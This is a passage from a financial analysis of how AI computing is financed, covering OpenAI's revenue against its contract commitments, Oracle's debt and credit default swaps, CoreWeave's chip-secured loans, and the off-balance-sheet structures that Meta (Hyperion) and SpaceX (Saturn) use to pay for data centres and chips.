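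Either company's expected date for AGI is hard to infer from this bargain. If OpenAI had been confident that a panel would verify AGI by 2028, it would have been giving up two years of relief from revenue sharing. But it got a cap on the payments and access to more customers in return, so it might have accepted the trade even if it expected AGI soon. Microsoft may have wanted to remove the risk from AGI whether it thought that risk was close or remote. The contracts do show that investors with unusually good access to OpenAI preferred calendar dates to a payment schedule based on AGI. Even Amazon's reported condition could be met by a listing instead of AGI.

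### OpenAI's revenue and its bills

OpenAI's revenue was $13.1 billion in all of 2025 and about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but it has recently stopped growing. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, put annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below an internal target. That implies a target of roughly $62 billion. People familiar with the business blamed the lacklustre reception of GPT-6.2.

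Annualised revenue measures the current pace of sales. OpenAI calculates it by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. When sales are rising, this gives a higher figure than multiplying the last quarter's revenue by four, which would give $40 billion. According to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), investors were hearing a figure of $70 billion in late September, which apparently included gross sales by OpenAI's partners, and the corrected figure in October was about $50 billion. Only the lower figure should matter to a lender, because OpenAI can't pay its bills with a partner's revenue.

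The same article, which is strongly critical of OpenAI, describes a Wall Street Journal chart based on data from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. OpenAI's share of business spending, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after the release of GPT-6 in September, then fell to the mid-30s. OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, so the swings are probably smaller elsewhere, but they still suggest that OpenAI loses some of its revenue when it loses its lead.

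The commitments last much longer. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle ($300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion) total $688 billion, though some of Amazon's payments fall after 2030. If the full $750 billion comes due by then, OpenAI will need an average of about $185 billion a year. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September.

Whether OpenAI can pay depends heavily on its 2027 revenue, which it has told investors will be $105 billion, three times the 2026 figure. If it reaches that forecast and can spend all $130 billion, its revenue would then have to grow about 27% a year until 2030 to cover the commitments. If it takes in only $70 billion in 2027, the required growth rises to about 57% a year. Both calculations exclude staff, marketing and Microsoft's revenue share, so OpenAI would need to grow faster than this. It will almost certainly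 have to raise more money, renegotiate some contracts or both.

Raising money became harder for OpenAI in the autumn. It set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It then lowered the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics (2026). The first $11 billion arrived on 6 November, from investors including Coatue and T. Rowe Price. The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* reported in December that OpenAI was still trying to raise the full $20 billion, which would cover less than six weeks of its average commitments.

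The new investors still accepted a price far above March's, and the ones named are mostly fund managers with no chips to sell, so their money is better evidence of confidence than a supplier's. But private investors alone are unlikely to supply what OpenAI needs. A public listing would give it access to far more buyers, but OpenAI has postponed that until 2027, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). It will therefore have to publish full accounts and persuade the public to buy its shares in the same year that it must triple its revenue.

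### How Oracle paid for its side

RCR Wireless' *That $30 billion a year Oracle deal?* (2025) describes Oracle's contract with OpenAI, which first came to light in July 2025, as a deal for about 4.5 gigawatts of capacity at $30 billion a year. According to DIGITIMES, later reports put the total higher, at $300 billion over five years. If both descriptions cover the same capacity, OpenAI will pay $60 billion a year, or about $13.3 billion per gigawatt. Based on Bernstein's costs, an owner needs about $13.7 billion a year per gigawatt to recover all its costs, including electricity, in five years with a 10% return. The contract therefore comes close to paying for the sites by itself, provided OpenAI uses all the capacity and pays for the full term.

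Some of Oracle's commitments last longer than OpenAI's. Oracle buys the chips but rents many of the buildings, and by February 2026 it had signed $261 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centres. Primary Ignition's *Oracle Cloud Revenue Growth Hits 30% as $664B Backlog Mounts* (2026) gives their length as 15 to 19 years. Five years into a 15-year lease with level rent, two-thirds of the rent remains unpaid. If OpenAI left at that point, Oracle would have to find another tenant, use the buildings itself or pay for empty space. Some of these leases serve other customers, but OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's contracted future revenue, which reached $664 billion in August.

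To pay for construction and chips, Oracle and its landlords have used nearly every kind of finance available.

| Period | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Bank loans to developers of sites that Oracle will rent in Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico | about $56bn |
| Year to May 2026 | Oracle's own debt, including $18bn of bonds sold in September 2025 | $43bn |
| February 2026 | Preferred shares that later convert into ordinary shares | $5bn |
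| June to August 2026 | Ordinary shares sold gradually on the stock exchange | $20bn |
| November 2026 | Ordinary shares at $116 each | $10bn |
| November 2026 | Notes paying 7% to 8.65% interest | $10bn |

The developers' bank loans do not appear as Oracle's borrowing, but the developers need Oracle's rent to repay them. The Los Angeles Times' *Morgan Stanley warns Oracle its credit protection nearing record high* (2025) describes loan packages of $38 billion and about $18 billion. OpenAI's customers pay OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle, Oracle pays the developers, and the developers repay the banks.

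Oracle has also obtained money from customers and suppliers. Most of the growth in its backlog in the first half of 2026 came from AI contracts in which customers either paid for the chips in advance or brought their own. In the quarter to August, Oracle spent $28.45 billion on capital equipment, or $17.97 billion after subtracting these prepayments, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Its free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion. If Oracle counts the prepayments as cash from operations, its free cash flow without them would have been about minus $16 billion.

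Prepayment moves risk from Oracle's lenders to its customers. If a customer that has paid for the chips stops renting, Oracle has no bank loan to repay for them. This makes Oracle's newer contracts safer. OpenAI signed its main contract in 2025, before Oracle began to rely on prepayment, and may have prepaid less.

Vendor finance, in which a supplier delivers equipment and accepts payment later, does less to reduce Oracle's risk, because Oracle still owes the money, but to the supplier instead of a bank. Oracle (2026) includes vendor finance and leases in its own definition of net debt, and aims to bring that total below 3.5 times adjusted EBITDA in the year to May 2029.

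### What "fully funded" covers

On 20 November 2026 Oracle announced that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It had told investors in October that it would raise no more than $20 billion in additional capital through May 2030, and had completed both halves of that plan within days. CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* reported that Oracle also said its vendor financing was in place and any further talks with suppliers were optional.

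The statement is only about whether Oracle can afford to build what it has promised. It holds only if costs stay near the forecast, which they have not done before. S&P Global Ratings had expected Oracle's capital expenditure in the year to May 2027 to be $60 billion, but Oracle now plans $90 billion to $95 billion, mostly because of more expensive components and new contracts. S&P expects a cash deficit of nearly $42 billion that year, and Oracle has raised roughly that amount, $40 billion, since June. Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow until the first half of 2028, so it must cover the months after May 2027 with existing cash, vendor finance and prepayments.

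The $20 billion limit also excludes refinancing. Oracle had $125 billion of debt in August. As old bonds fall due, it will have to replace many of them at current yields, which are far higher than those it paid a few years ago.

The funding increases Oracle's exposure to OpenAI, because Oracle will have spent the money on data centres by the time it learns whether OpenAI can pay for them. When S&P downgraded Oracle in July, it said that if OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle could be left with enormous leases it could not exit, or have to find new tenants on worse terms (PPC Land, 2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google could use some spare capacity for their own products, but Oracle has less work of its own to run on AI chips.

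Oracle has an older business that OpenAI's failure would not destroy. It sells software, business applications, services and hardware, and brought in about $11.9 billion in the quarter to August, a rate of roughly $48 billion a year. Cloud infrastructure brought in $7.4 billion that quarter. At an average of 6%, interest on $135 billion of debt would be about $8 billion a year, and the $261 billion of new leases would add perhaps $15 billion a year in rent. After staff and other costs, the older business could probably pay the interest, but would struggle to pay the rent as well. If OpenAI failed, Oracle's survival would depend largely on how quickly it could rent the leased space to someone else.

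### The price of insuring Oracle

In July, S&P downgraded Oracle from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, so another cut would make its bonds junk. S&P would consider another cut if Oracle's debt seemed likely to stay above 4.5 times its earnings by S&P's measure, or if Oracle no longer seemed on course for positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029. S&P would also consider one if it took a negative view of the AI industry as a whole, so Oracle could lose its investment-grade rating even if it met all its own targets.

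Bond investors had stopped treating Oracle as a typical investment-grade company well before then. When it sold its November notes, the longest-dated yielded 3.35 percentage points more than US Treasuries, about the usual spread for junk bonds, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*. Orders still peaked at $38 billion for $10 billion of notes, so Oracle could clearly borrow if it paid enough interest. The buyers of its new shares did worse, losing nearly 13% by 20 November, according to ABC Money's *Oracle says OpenAI deal is fully funded after final capital raise* (2026).

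The price of credit default swaps on Oracle has risen even more sharply. In November 2025, insuring $10 million of its debt for five years cost about $111,000 a year. On 4 December 2026, the day after the report on OpenAI's revenue, it cost about $385,000, a record, according to CNA's *Oracle's five-year CDS widens to new peak, bond yield hits record high*. The highest price during the 2008 financial crisis was $198,000. The December 2026 price would imply about a 27% chance that Oracle defaults within five years, if it reflected only default risk and lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default.

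That is probably too high. Mint's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* reported in 2025 that traders were using Oracle's swaps to bet against AI in general, because Oracle was weaker than the other large cloud companies and its swaps were easy to trade. These traders could profit from a rise in the price without expecting Oracle to default. Banks that had lent to the developers of Oracle's sites were also buying protection. Trading in swaps can be thin, so a few large orders can move the price.

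Hedging can't explain everything, though, because Oracle's bonds fell too. The yield on its 2036 bond reached 8.91% on 4 December, and its shares dropped 7.8% to their lowest in more than three years. Bonds of CoreWeave, which also depends heavily on OpenAI, fell to record lows the same day. Nothing in Oracle's accounts had changed since its November statement. Investors marked down its debt because OpenAI had sold fewer subscriptions and less computing than it had hoped.

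Some bondholders are suing Oracle over the $18 billion of notes it sold in September 2025, alleging that it concealed its plans to borrow more and its dependence on OpenAI. A New York court refused to dismiss the case on 2 December 2026, according to *Oracle Anleihen*. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true. If the bondholders win, companies that borrow to serve one AI developer may have to disclose much more about that developer before selling bonds.

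## CoreWeave: loans secured on chips and contracts

CoreWeave started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner and now rents Nvidia chips to OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others. It has no older business to support it, and all three main rating agencies rate it junk. It can still borrow cheaply through subsidiaries that each own specific chips and the contracts with the customers who use them. In early December 2026, investors lent one of these subsidiaries $4.35 billion at roughly 7%, while CoreWeave's own bonds yielded between 16% and 18%.

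### From contract to final repayment

CoreWeave's subsidiaries borrow through delayed-draw term loans. The lenders commit a fixed sum, which the borrower draws in parts as equipment arrives and repays by a set date. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), signed in May for a $3.1 billion loan, describes the process in detail, with the customers' names blacked out.

CoreWeave first signs contracts with customers and places them in a new subsidiary. The subsidiary buys the chips and asks the lenders for money. The lenders pay only once the equipment has arrived at or near the data centre, the halls that will house it have power, and the site has contracts for enough electricity for the full length of the customer's contract. They then advance 71.42% of the capital cost, and CoreWeave provides the rest. The subsidiary pays a fee of 0.5% a year on any money it has not yet drawn.

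In return, the subsidiary pledges nearly everything it owns, including the chips, its bank accounts and the customer contracts. The lenders also have a claim on the shares in the subsidiary, so after a default they could take over the whole business without moving the machines.

Once the computers are running, the customers pay the subsidiary, which covers electricity, insurance and other running costs, then pays interest and principal every month. It must also keep a reserve equal to three months' interest and one month's principal. It can send cash to CoreWeave only if the reserve is full, it has made every payment due and it is not in default. If a serious breach gives either side the right to end a customer contract, a "cash trap" keeps the money in the subsidiary, where the lenders can reach it. The loan matures in November 2031, after which CoreWeave owns the chips free of debt.

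The subsidiary's income after running costs must be at least 1.35 times its interest and principal payments. At that minimum, that income could fall by 26% before it failed to cover those payments.

### What a better customer is worth

The terms depend mostly on who the customer is. In March 2026 another subsidiary arranged to borrow up to $8.5 billion against Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Moody's rated the loan A3, well within investment grade. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised CoreWeave, described it as the first investment-grade financing backed by GPUs. The interest rate was 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, an overnight US lending rate. The May loan costs 4.5 points above SOFR because its two large customers lack investment-grade ratings, as CoreWeave disclosed.

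| Loan | Customers | Size | Points above benchmark | Guarantee from CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI | $2.6bn | 4.00 | For one of the two borrowers |
| March 2026 | Meta | $8.5bn | 2.25 | Only for specified "bad acts" |
| May 2026 | Two large companies without investment-grade ratings | $3.1bn | 4.50 | Full |
| August 2026 | AI, financial and technology companies on contracts averaging three years | $2.6bn | 5.50 | Yes |
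| December 2026 | Meta | $4.35bn | 3.00 | Not yet disclosed |

Lenders relying on Meta also accepted weaker protection. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports that the March loan requires income of only 1.15 times debt payments. CoreWeave is liable on that loan only for "bad acts", which usually means fraud and similar misconduct, whereas it guarantees the May loan in full.

A strong customer also lets CoreWeave borrow a larger share of the cost of equipment. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of the company's filed contracts, describes an older loan that advances 90% against one class of contract and 75% against another. Press reports identify the customers as Microsoft and OpenAI respectively. CoreWeave expected its December loan to cover more than 90% of the cost of the equipment for Meta. It would then have to find less than $100 million itself for every $1 billion of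 that equipment, compared with $286 million for the customers behind the May loan.

CoreWeave's own share of the funding is the expensive part. Suppose the benchmark is 4% and CoreWeave raises its share at 17%, about the yield on its bonds. Equipment for Meta then costs about 8% a year to finance (90% at 7% and 10% at 17%), while equipment for the customers behind the May loan costs about 11%. CoreWeave can reduce this cost by asking customers to pay in advance.

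### One company, two interest rates

CoreWeave's bonds lost value throughout the autumn. Those due in 2031 and 2032 yielded nearly 15% in mid-October, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave shares fall 16%, bond yields near 15%*. On 25 November, one of the 2031 bonds yielded a record 18%, and the price of default insurance implied a more than 70% chance that CoreWeave would default within five years. The Business Times' *CoreWeave's banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week* reported that CoreWeave's existing chip loans were trading at around their full value that same day.

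Investors ordered more than $10 billion of the new loan, and the banks cut the spread from 3.25 percentage points to 3, according to UDN's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本*. The bonds due in 2032 recovered that week from 71.75 to 79.25 cents on the dollar. But on 4 December, after the report that OpenAI had missed its revenue target, the 2031 bonds again yielded nearly 18% at times, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*.

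The annuity formula converts these yields into yearly payments. If a borrower repays a loan of P in n equal yearly payments of A, at an interest rate of r, the payments must together be worth P today:

P = A/(1 + r) + A/(1 + r)² + … + A/(1 + r)ⁿ

Summing the series and solving for A gives:

A = Pr / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

For a $1 billion loan repaid over six years, the annual payment A is about $210 million at 7% interest and $271 million at 16%. Total interest is $259 million at 7% and $628 million at 16%. A group of chips that earns $240 million a year after running costs could therefore repay the loan at 7% but not at 16%.

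CoreWeave's existing bonds carry fixed interest of between 9% and 9.75%, but it would have to offer roughly 16% on new unsecured debt.

A lender to the Meta subsidiary has to judge whether Meta will pay and whether CoreWeave will deliver the computing. Meta can pay from advertising whether or not AGI arrives. The loan's yield was only about one percentage point above the 5.85% Meta paid on its own five-year notes in November. Until August 2026, the customer contracts also lasted at least as long as the loans, so lenders did not have to estimate what the chips would earn after the contracts ended.

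Bondholders have a claim on CoreWeave itself, which entitles them only to what its subsidiaries can pass on to it after paying their own lenders. That money comes from the profit on current contracts and, later, from renting out chips after CoreWeave has repaid the loans on them. The later income depends on demand for AI computing around 2030, when the chips will compete with much newer ones. Bondholders therefore have to judge how useful AI and how scarce computing will be, which Meta's lenders largely don't need to do.

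Holders of CoreWeave's convertible notes have no better claim than ordinary bondholders. They also have an option to take shares, but for one issue CoreWeave (2025) set the conversion price at about $107.80 a share, more than double the share price in late November 2026. That option is worth little unless the share price recovers. Shareholders are paid last. Ehsan (2026), in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*, points out that Meta is only the customer and that CoreWeave owes the debt.

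The bonds yield around ten percentage points more than the loan, mainly because bond investors are charging for the risk that CoreWeave will have too little left to repay them after paying its secured lenders. The form of the debt explains some of the gap, but the gap is too large to come from that alone. CoreWeave repays the loan's principal gradually, while it repays the bonds' principal all at the end. Insurers that cannot hold much junk debt can also buy the loan if it gets the investment-grade rating the banks expect.

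### Late delivery and cancelled contracts

CoreWeave says 98% of its revenue comes from take-or-pay contracts, but customers owe money only for computing that it makes available. If a data centre opens late, the payments start late. Under the May loan, lenders protect themselves by withholding most of the money until the equipment has arrived and the halls have power, so a late building mostly delays their lending. The money from the December loan goes into an escrow account that CoreWeave can draw on to buy the chips.

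CoreWeave's lenders have already given it more time on the OpenAI loan. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) records terms agreed in December 2025. CoreWeave had to send monthly updates until May 2026, with confirmation from a construction consultant if possible, which suggests that lenders were worried about the building schedule. The subsidiary does not have to meet its minimum 1.40 ratio of income to debt payments until after October 2027, more than two years after the loan began.

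In the meantime, the subsidiary has to bill or receive at least 85% of an agreed forecast. The test compares the bills for one quarter with the cash forecast for the same quarter a year later, so OpenAI apparently has about 360 days to pay. Until late October 2026, CoreWeave could make up any shortfall with its own money as often as it liked, and since then it can do so in no more than three months out of any four. The lenders chose to wait, which was sensible because seizing chips from an unfinished data centre would have earned them nothing. CoreWeave agreed to terms requiring it to cover the shortfall.

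Cape Fear Advisors found that OpenAI can cancel an order after a 30-day delay caused by events outside CoreWeave's control, and recover any prepaid fees for computing it did not receive. Meta has a similar right, but CoreWeave redacted the length of the delay. CoreWeave will probably have spent the prepaid money on construction by then, so a customer seeking a refund would be competing with bondholders for CoreWeave's remaining cash.

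By late November, CoreWeave had disclosed no cash trap, refund or termination. In the third quarter, however, it moved $1.9 billion of prepayments out of deferred revenue, the account for money received for services not yet supplied, because the contracts had become cancellable.

### If chip prices fall or a customer defaults

A fall in chip prices hurts a secured lender only if the customer stops paying the agreed rent, because the lender then has to rent the chips to someone else or sell them. The table compares the debt on $1 billion of equipment with two estimates of the equipment's value. It assumes six equal yearly payments on both loans, which simplifies the real schedules.

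| Years after purchase | Debt: 90% advance at 7% | Debt: 71% advance at 8.5% | Value if it falls evenly to zero over six years | Value if it falls evenly to zero over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $640m | $514m | $667m | $500m |
| 3 | $496m | $401m | $500m | $250m |
| 4 | $341m | $278m | $333m | $0 |

With a 90% advance, the debt almost equals the value of the equipment even if the equipment lasts six years, as the May loan agreement assumes. If the equipment loses its value in four years, lenders who seize it after three years recover only about half of what they are owed. The safety of the Meta loans therefore comes mainly from Meta's promise to pay, and describing them as "secured on chips" is misleading.

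The 71% loan leaves lenders a larger margin, but they may need it sooner because the two customers behind the May loan are more likely to default than Meta. Those customers are most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, and chip prices would probably be low then too. If a customer defaulted after three years and the chips sold for $250 million, lenders would still be owed about $151 million, which CoreWeave would have to pay under its guarantee. But CoreWeave would be less able to pay after losing a large customer, and the lenders' claim would compete with those of ordinary bondholders.

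Lenders on the August loan rely on future demand even if no customer defaults, because the loan lasts about five years and the contracts behind it average only three. If CoreWeave made equal yearly payments at 9.5% interest, about 46% of the loan would remain when the average contract ended. CoreWeave (2026) presented the loan as evidence of lenders' confidence in long-term demand for its chips. But the lenders charged the highest spread of the five loans in the table, and Moody's rated the loan Ba2, which is junk.

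The rental market for older chips is strong for now. CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said in early December that the company was renting out chips from two older Nvidia generations at prices 30% to 50% above those in the original contracts, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Sees Under $5 Billion in New Capital Needed for 2027 Backlog*. About 130,000 chips will become available for new contracts in 2027, and he estimated they could bring in $4 billion a year, or about $30,800 per chip ($3.50 an hour). These prices would comfortably protect a lender who had to find a new customer. But they are the result of a shortage, and a large customer's default would put many chips on the market at once.

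Lenders relying on Meta's payments still face the risk that CoreWeave fails. If it did, a cash trap in the March loan would stop the subsidiary's money from flowing up to the bankrupt parent. But Meta pays only for computing it receives, so somebody would have to keep running the machines and paying the landlord. Lenders could probably hire another operator, because Meta would want the service to continue. The loan is still riskier than a Meta bond, which Meta has to repay whatever happens to CoreWeave.

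### Can CoreWeave pay its debts?

CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $3.66 billion for the third quarter, up 168% from a year earlier, and operating profit of $207 million. Net interest was $846 million, more than four times the operating profit, so the company lost $709 million. It expects interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in the fourth quarter.

The Israeli newspaper Globes reports that CoreWeave owed $47.5 billion at the end of September 2026, of which nearly $11 billion falls due in 2027, and had $5.7 billion of credit it had not yet drawn. It also reports that CoreWeave's operations brought in $5.6 billion over the first nine months of that year, while the company spent $23.6 billion in cash on property and equipment.

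Management bases its case on CoreWeave's $132.5 billion contract backlog, which was 2.8 times the debt. finanzen.at's *CoreWeave* (2026) reports that the company told investors these commitments fully repay the debt on its equipment during the first contracts. Any later rent would come from debt-free chips. Agrawal said that CoreWeave needed less than $5 billion of new capital at the parent company to serve its 2027 backlog, if it signed no more contracts. He expected $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits within weeks, and said the company did not intend to sell more junk bonds through 2027 at current yields.

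The backlog is less reassuring than it looks. It is revenue, from which CoreWeave must pay for electricity, rent and staff. CoreWeave earns it only by delivering the service, and much of it requires equipment that is not yet running. At the third quarter's rate, CoreWeave would take in about $73 billion over five years, roughly the length of its longer contracts. The remaining $60 billion or so of the backlog must come from additional capacity or higher prices. CoreWeave will have to borrow more to build that capacity, and comparing the whole backlog with today's debt leaves that borrowing out.

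The payments due in 2027 will be harder to meet. CoreWeave expects to end 2026 with annualised revenue of $20 billion to $21 billion. If it keeps its third-quarter EBITDA margin of 62%, it would earn about $12.7 billion a year before interest. Interest at the fourth-quarter rate would take about $4.4 billion, leaving $8.3 billion to repay nearly $11 billion of maturing debt, before any spending on new equipment. Growth during 2027 could close that gap, and prepayments could cover it for a time. But CoreWeave also needs the prepayments for construction, so it depends on lenders continuing to finance its new contracts.

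Short seller Jim Chanos, who profits if the shares fall, argues that the business earns too little to justify the borrowing. He puts its pre-tax return on invested capital at 2% to 3%, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). CoreWeave's debt costs an average of 7.9%. Agrawal says a typical five-year contract at current prices, followed by a one-year renewal, would return more than 30% a year before financing costs. By the annuity formula, a 30% return over those six years means about $378 million a year on $1 billion of equipment, enough to repay debt even at 16%.

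Both could be right, because Agrawal is describing new contracts and Chanos is describing the whole company. CoreWeave signed many of its current contracts at lower prices, and it is paying for sites that do not yet earn much. About $9 billion of its infrastructure was still under construction, but excluding that would raise Chanos's figure by less than half a percentage point. CoreWeave's overall return must therefore rise a lot to exceed the cost of its debt. The company does not expect a profit, even on its adjusted measure, until 2028.

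CoreWeave faces a longer-term risk because its building leases run for 12 to 15 years, according to Cape Fear Advisors, while its long customer contracts run for four or five. It also has unsecured bonds to repay in 2030, 2031 and 2032, when many of the contracts it signed in 2025 and 2026 will have ended. By then, its secured lenders should have received most of their money. Repayment of the bonds will depend on what customers are willing to pay to use ageing chips, or on new investors being willing to refinance the bonds.

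## SpaceX and Meta: separate companies that own the equipment

CoreWeave borrows through subsidiaries it owns, so their debts appear in its accounts. Meta and SpaceX have arranged to use equipment that belongs to companies they do not control. These companies borrow money to buy data centres or chips, then lease them to Meta or SpaceX, which owe rent rather than loan repayments. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, needs chips because it acquired his AI company, xAI.

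Lenders to these companies need a way to get their money back if the user stops renting. SpaceX signed a lease long enough to repay the whole debt. Meta wanted short leases, so it guaranteed the residual value of the buildings instead. The choice also affects how much of the obligation appears in the user's accounts, and when.

### Who owns Hyperion

Hyperion is a data-centre campus of about two gigawatts in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta transferred the land and unfinished buildings to a joint venture, in which funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion of cash, and the venture paid about $3 billion to Meta, according to Meta (2025). The expected cost of $27 billion covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but no chips. This is about $13 billion per gigawatt, close to Bernstein's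 estimate for similar items.

Most of the money came from bonds due in 2049. Beignet Investor, a company created to finance the project, sold $27.3 billion of them. The fund manager Pimco bought $18 billion, according to Mint's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street*, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

Meta's leases start in 2029 and last four years, with options to renew for a total of up to 20 years. Large cloud companies normally lease data centres for at least 10 years, according to Bisnow. Meta has committed to $12.31 billion of rent for the initial terms, or about $3.1 billion a year, according to its first-quarter accounts (Meta, 2026). If Beignet repaid its bonds in 20 equal yearly payments from 2029, each would be about $2.5 billion, so the rent would cover them. But after four years, when Meta could decline to renew, Beignet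 would still owe about $24 billion.

### How a residual-value guarantee works

A residual-value guarantee sets a minimum value for an asset. If the user leaves and the asset is worth less than the minimum, the guarantor pays the difference.

Suppose the guarantee is set at $20 billion, the company that owns the asset still owes its lenders $18 billion, and the asset sells for $12 billion. The guarantor pays $8 billion, which brings the total to $20 billion. The lenders get their $18 billion and the owners keep $2 billion. Without the guarantee, the lenders would have lost $6 billion and the owners would have received nothing.

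| Sale price | Guarantor pays | Lenders receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22bn | $0 | $18bn | $4bn |
| $12bn | $8bn | $18bn | $2bn |
| $5bn | $15bn | $18bn | $2bn |

If the asset is worth less than $20 billion, the guarantor bears the full shortfall, as if it had borrowed to buy the asset itself. Any gain above $20 billion goes to the owners.

Meta's guarantee starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and declines over time. It covers the first 16 years of operation, after which a fifth four-year lease would bring in enough rent to repay the remaining bonds. It also protects Blue Owl. If Meta left, Blue Owl would sell the campus and repay the bondholders first, then itself. Meta would make up any shortfall, including a modest profit for Blue Owl, Mint reports. Alexey Teplukhin, a managing director at Blue Owl, called this "a fixed-income risk with an equity-like return".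 According to Meta's accounts, certain other conditions must also be met before it pays.

Meta also carries most of the construction risk. It must pay full rent even if the buildings are late, though it gradually gets the money back through credits. It covers any costs above 105% of the budget, according to *Study*, a blog post by findvalue23 based on the rating report. The venture would therefore pay only about the first $1.35 billion of an overrun.

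Because of Meta's extensive support, S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta's AA-. No other agency rated them. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credited the guarantee with starting a bidding war among lenders. The bonds still pay 6.58%, compared with about 5.5% on similar Meta bonds. On $27.3 billion, the difference is about $295 million a year, which Meta in effect pays through its rent in return for the freedom to leave and for keeping the debt out of its accounts.

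### What Meta's accounts include

Under US accounting rules, a company must include such a venture's debts in its accounts if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the venture's results and is exposed to a significant share of the gains or losses. The guarantee clearly exposes Meta to losses, so the treatment depends on whether it has that power. Meta decided that the activities that matter most are finding new tenants and selling buildings, which it does not control, so it leaves the buildings and the bonds off its balance sheet.

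That judgement is open to challenge, because the venture needs new tenants only if Meta leaves, and Meta alone decides whether to renew. Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, an item that required especially difficult judgement. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) argues that keeping the debt off Meta's balance sheet is hard to reconcile with the risk investors thought they were taking when they bought the bonds.

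The leases will appear in Meta's accounts when they begin in 2029. A tenant records the rent for the period it has committed to, plus any renewals it is reasonably certain to take up. At a discount rate of 5.5%, four years of Hyperion rent would be a liability of about $11 billion, and 20 years at the same rent would be about $37 billion. Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it does not think a payment is probable, but the maximum possible loss given in a footnote is $45.99 billion, which includes Meta's stake, the rent, its future contributions and the full guarantee.

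### Saturn: a lease that repays the debt

SpaceX's lease leaves it much less freedom. In October 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Nvidia's Rubin chips and related equipment from an affiliate of Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, and to pay about $40 billion in principal. AzerNEWS's *SpaceX unveils $40B Apollo GPU lease deal* reports from SpaceX's filing that each batch of equipment has its own lease of five to five and a quarter years. Every quarter SpaceX pays one-twentieth of the batch's financed cost, plus a fixed rate of interest on the balance. The 20 payments repay the full financed cost, so nobody needs to guarantee what the chips will be worth after that.

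Saturn Funding Trust raises the money and passes it to a second entity, which buys the chips and leases them to SpaceX, according to UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026). On 19 November the trust sold about $32 billion of notes in three classes, listed in *SpaceX Anleihe* (2026). A secured loan brings the total to $43 billion or $44 billion, depending on the report. The equipment costs about $47.3 billion.

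| Class | Size | Interest | Final maturity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-2 | $4.4bn | 7.666% | 2031 | A3 (Moody's), A- (KBRA) |
| A-3 | $25.2bn | 8.259% | 2033 | A3 (Moody's), A- (KBRA) |
| B | $2.6bn | 8.759% | 2033 | Baa1 (Moody's, preliminary) |

The contract is a "hell-or-high-water" lease, according to a description quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*. SpaceX must keep paying even if the chips break or become obsolete, and it pays the running costs. CoreWeave's customers make a weaker promise, because they owe nothing for computing they do not receive.

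SpaceX cannot simply leave its leases, so investors lose money only if it defaults. They would then depend on selling the chips or leasing them to someone else, with no guarantor to make up a shortfall. Three years into the leases, SpaceX should owe about $16 billion of the original $40 billion. The chips would be worth about $24 billion if they lost their value evenly over six years, but only $12 billion if they lost it over four, which would leave investors $4 billion short. Class B would bear losses before class A, and the trust also has classes C, D and E, which presumably rank below class B.

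Saturn keeps the trust's notes off SpaceX's balance sheet, as some reports have said, but a representative of the rating agency KBRA said that SpaceX would have to recognise the related liabilities once the leases begin. SpaceX expects that to happen in the first half of 2027. In a finance lease like this one, the liability is close to what SpaceX would have owed if it had borrowed to buy the chips. SpaceX recorded a $4.5 billion liability for an earlier chip lease with Valor Equity Partners, according to gmt8press' *SpaceX's debt grew by nearly two-thirds last year* (2026).

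Borrowing also now covers a larger share of the equipment's cost. In February 2026 Apollo provided $3.5 billion, or 65%, of the $5.4 billion cost of another Valor chip purchase for SpaceX, according to State Street's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*. Saturn's package, including its junior notes, covers more than 90% of the cost.

### Would a bankrupt SpaceX keep paying?

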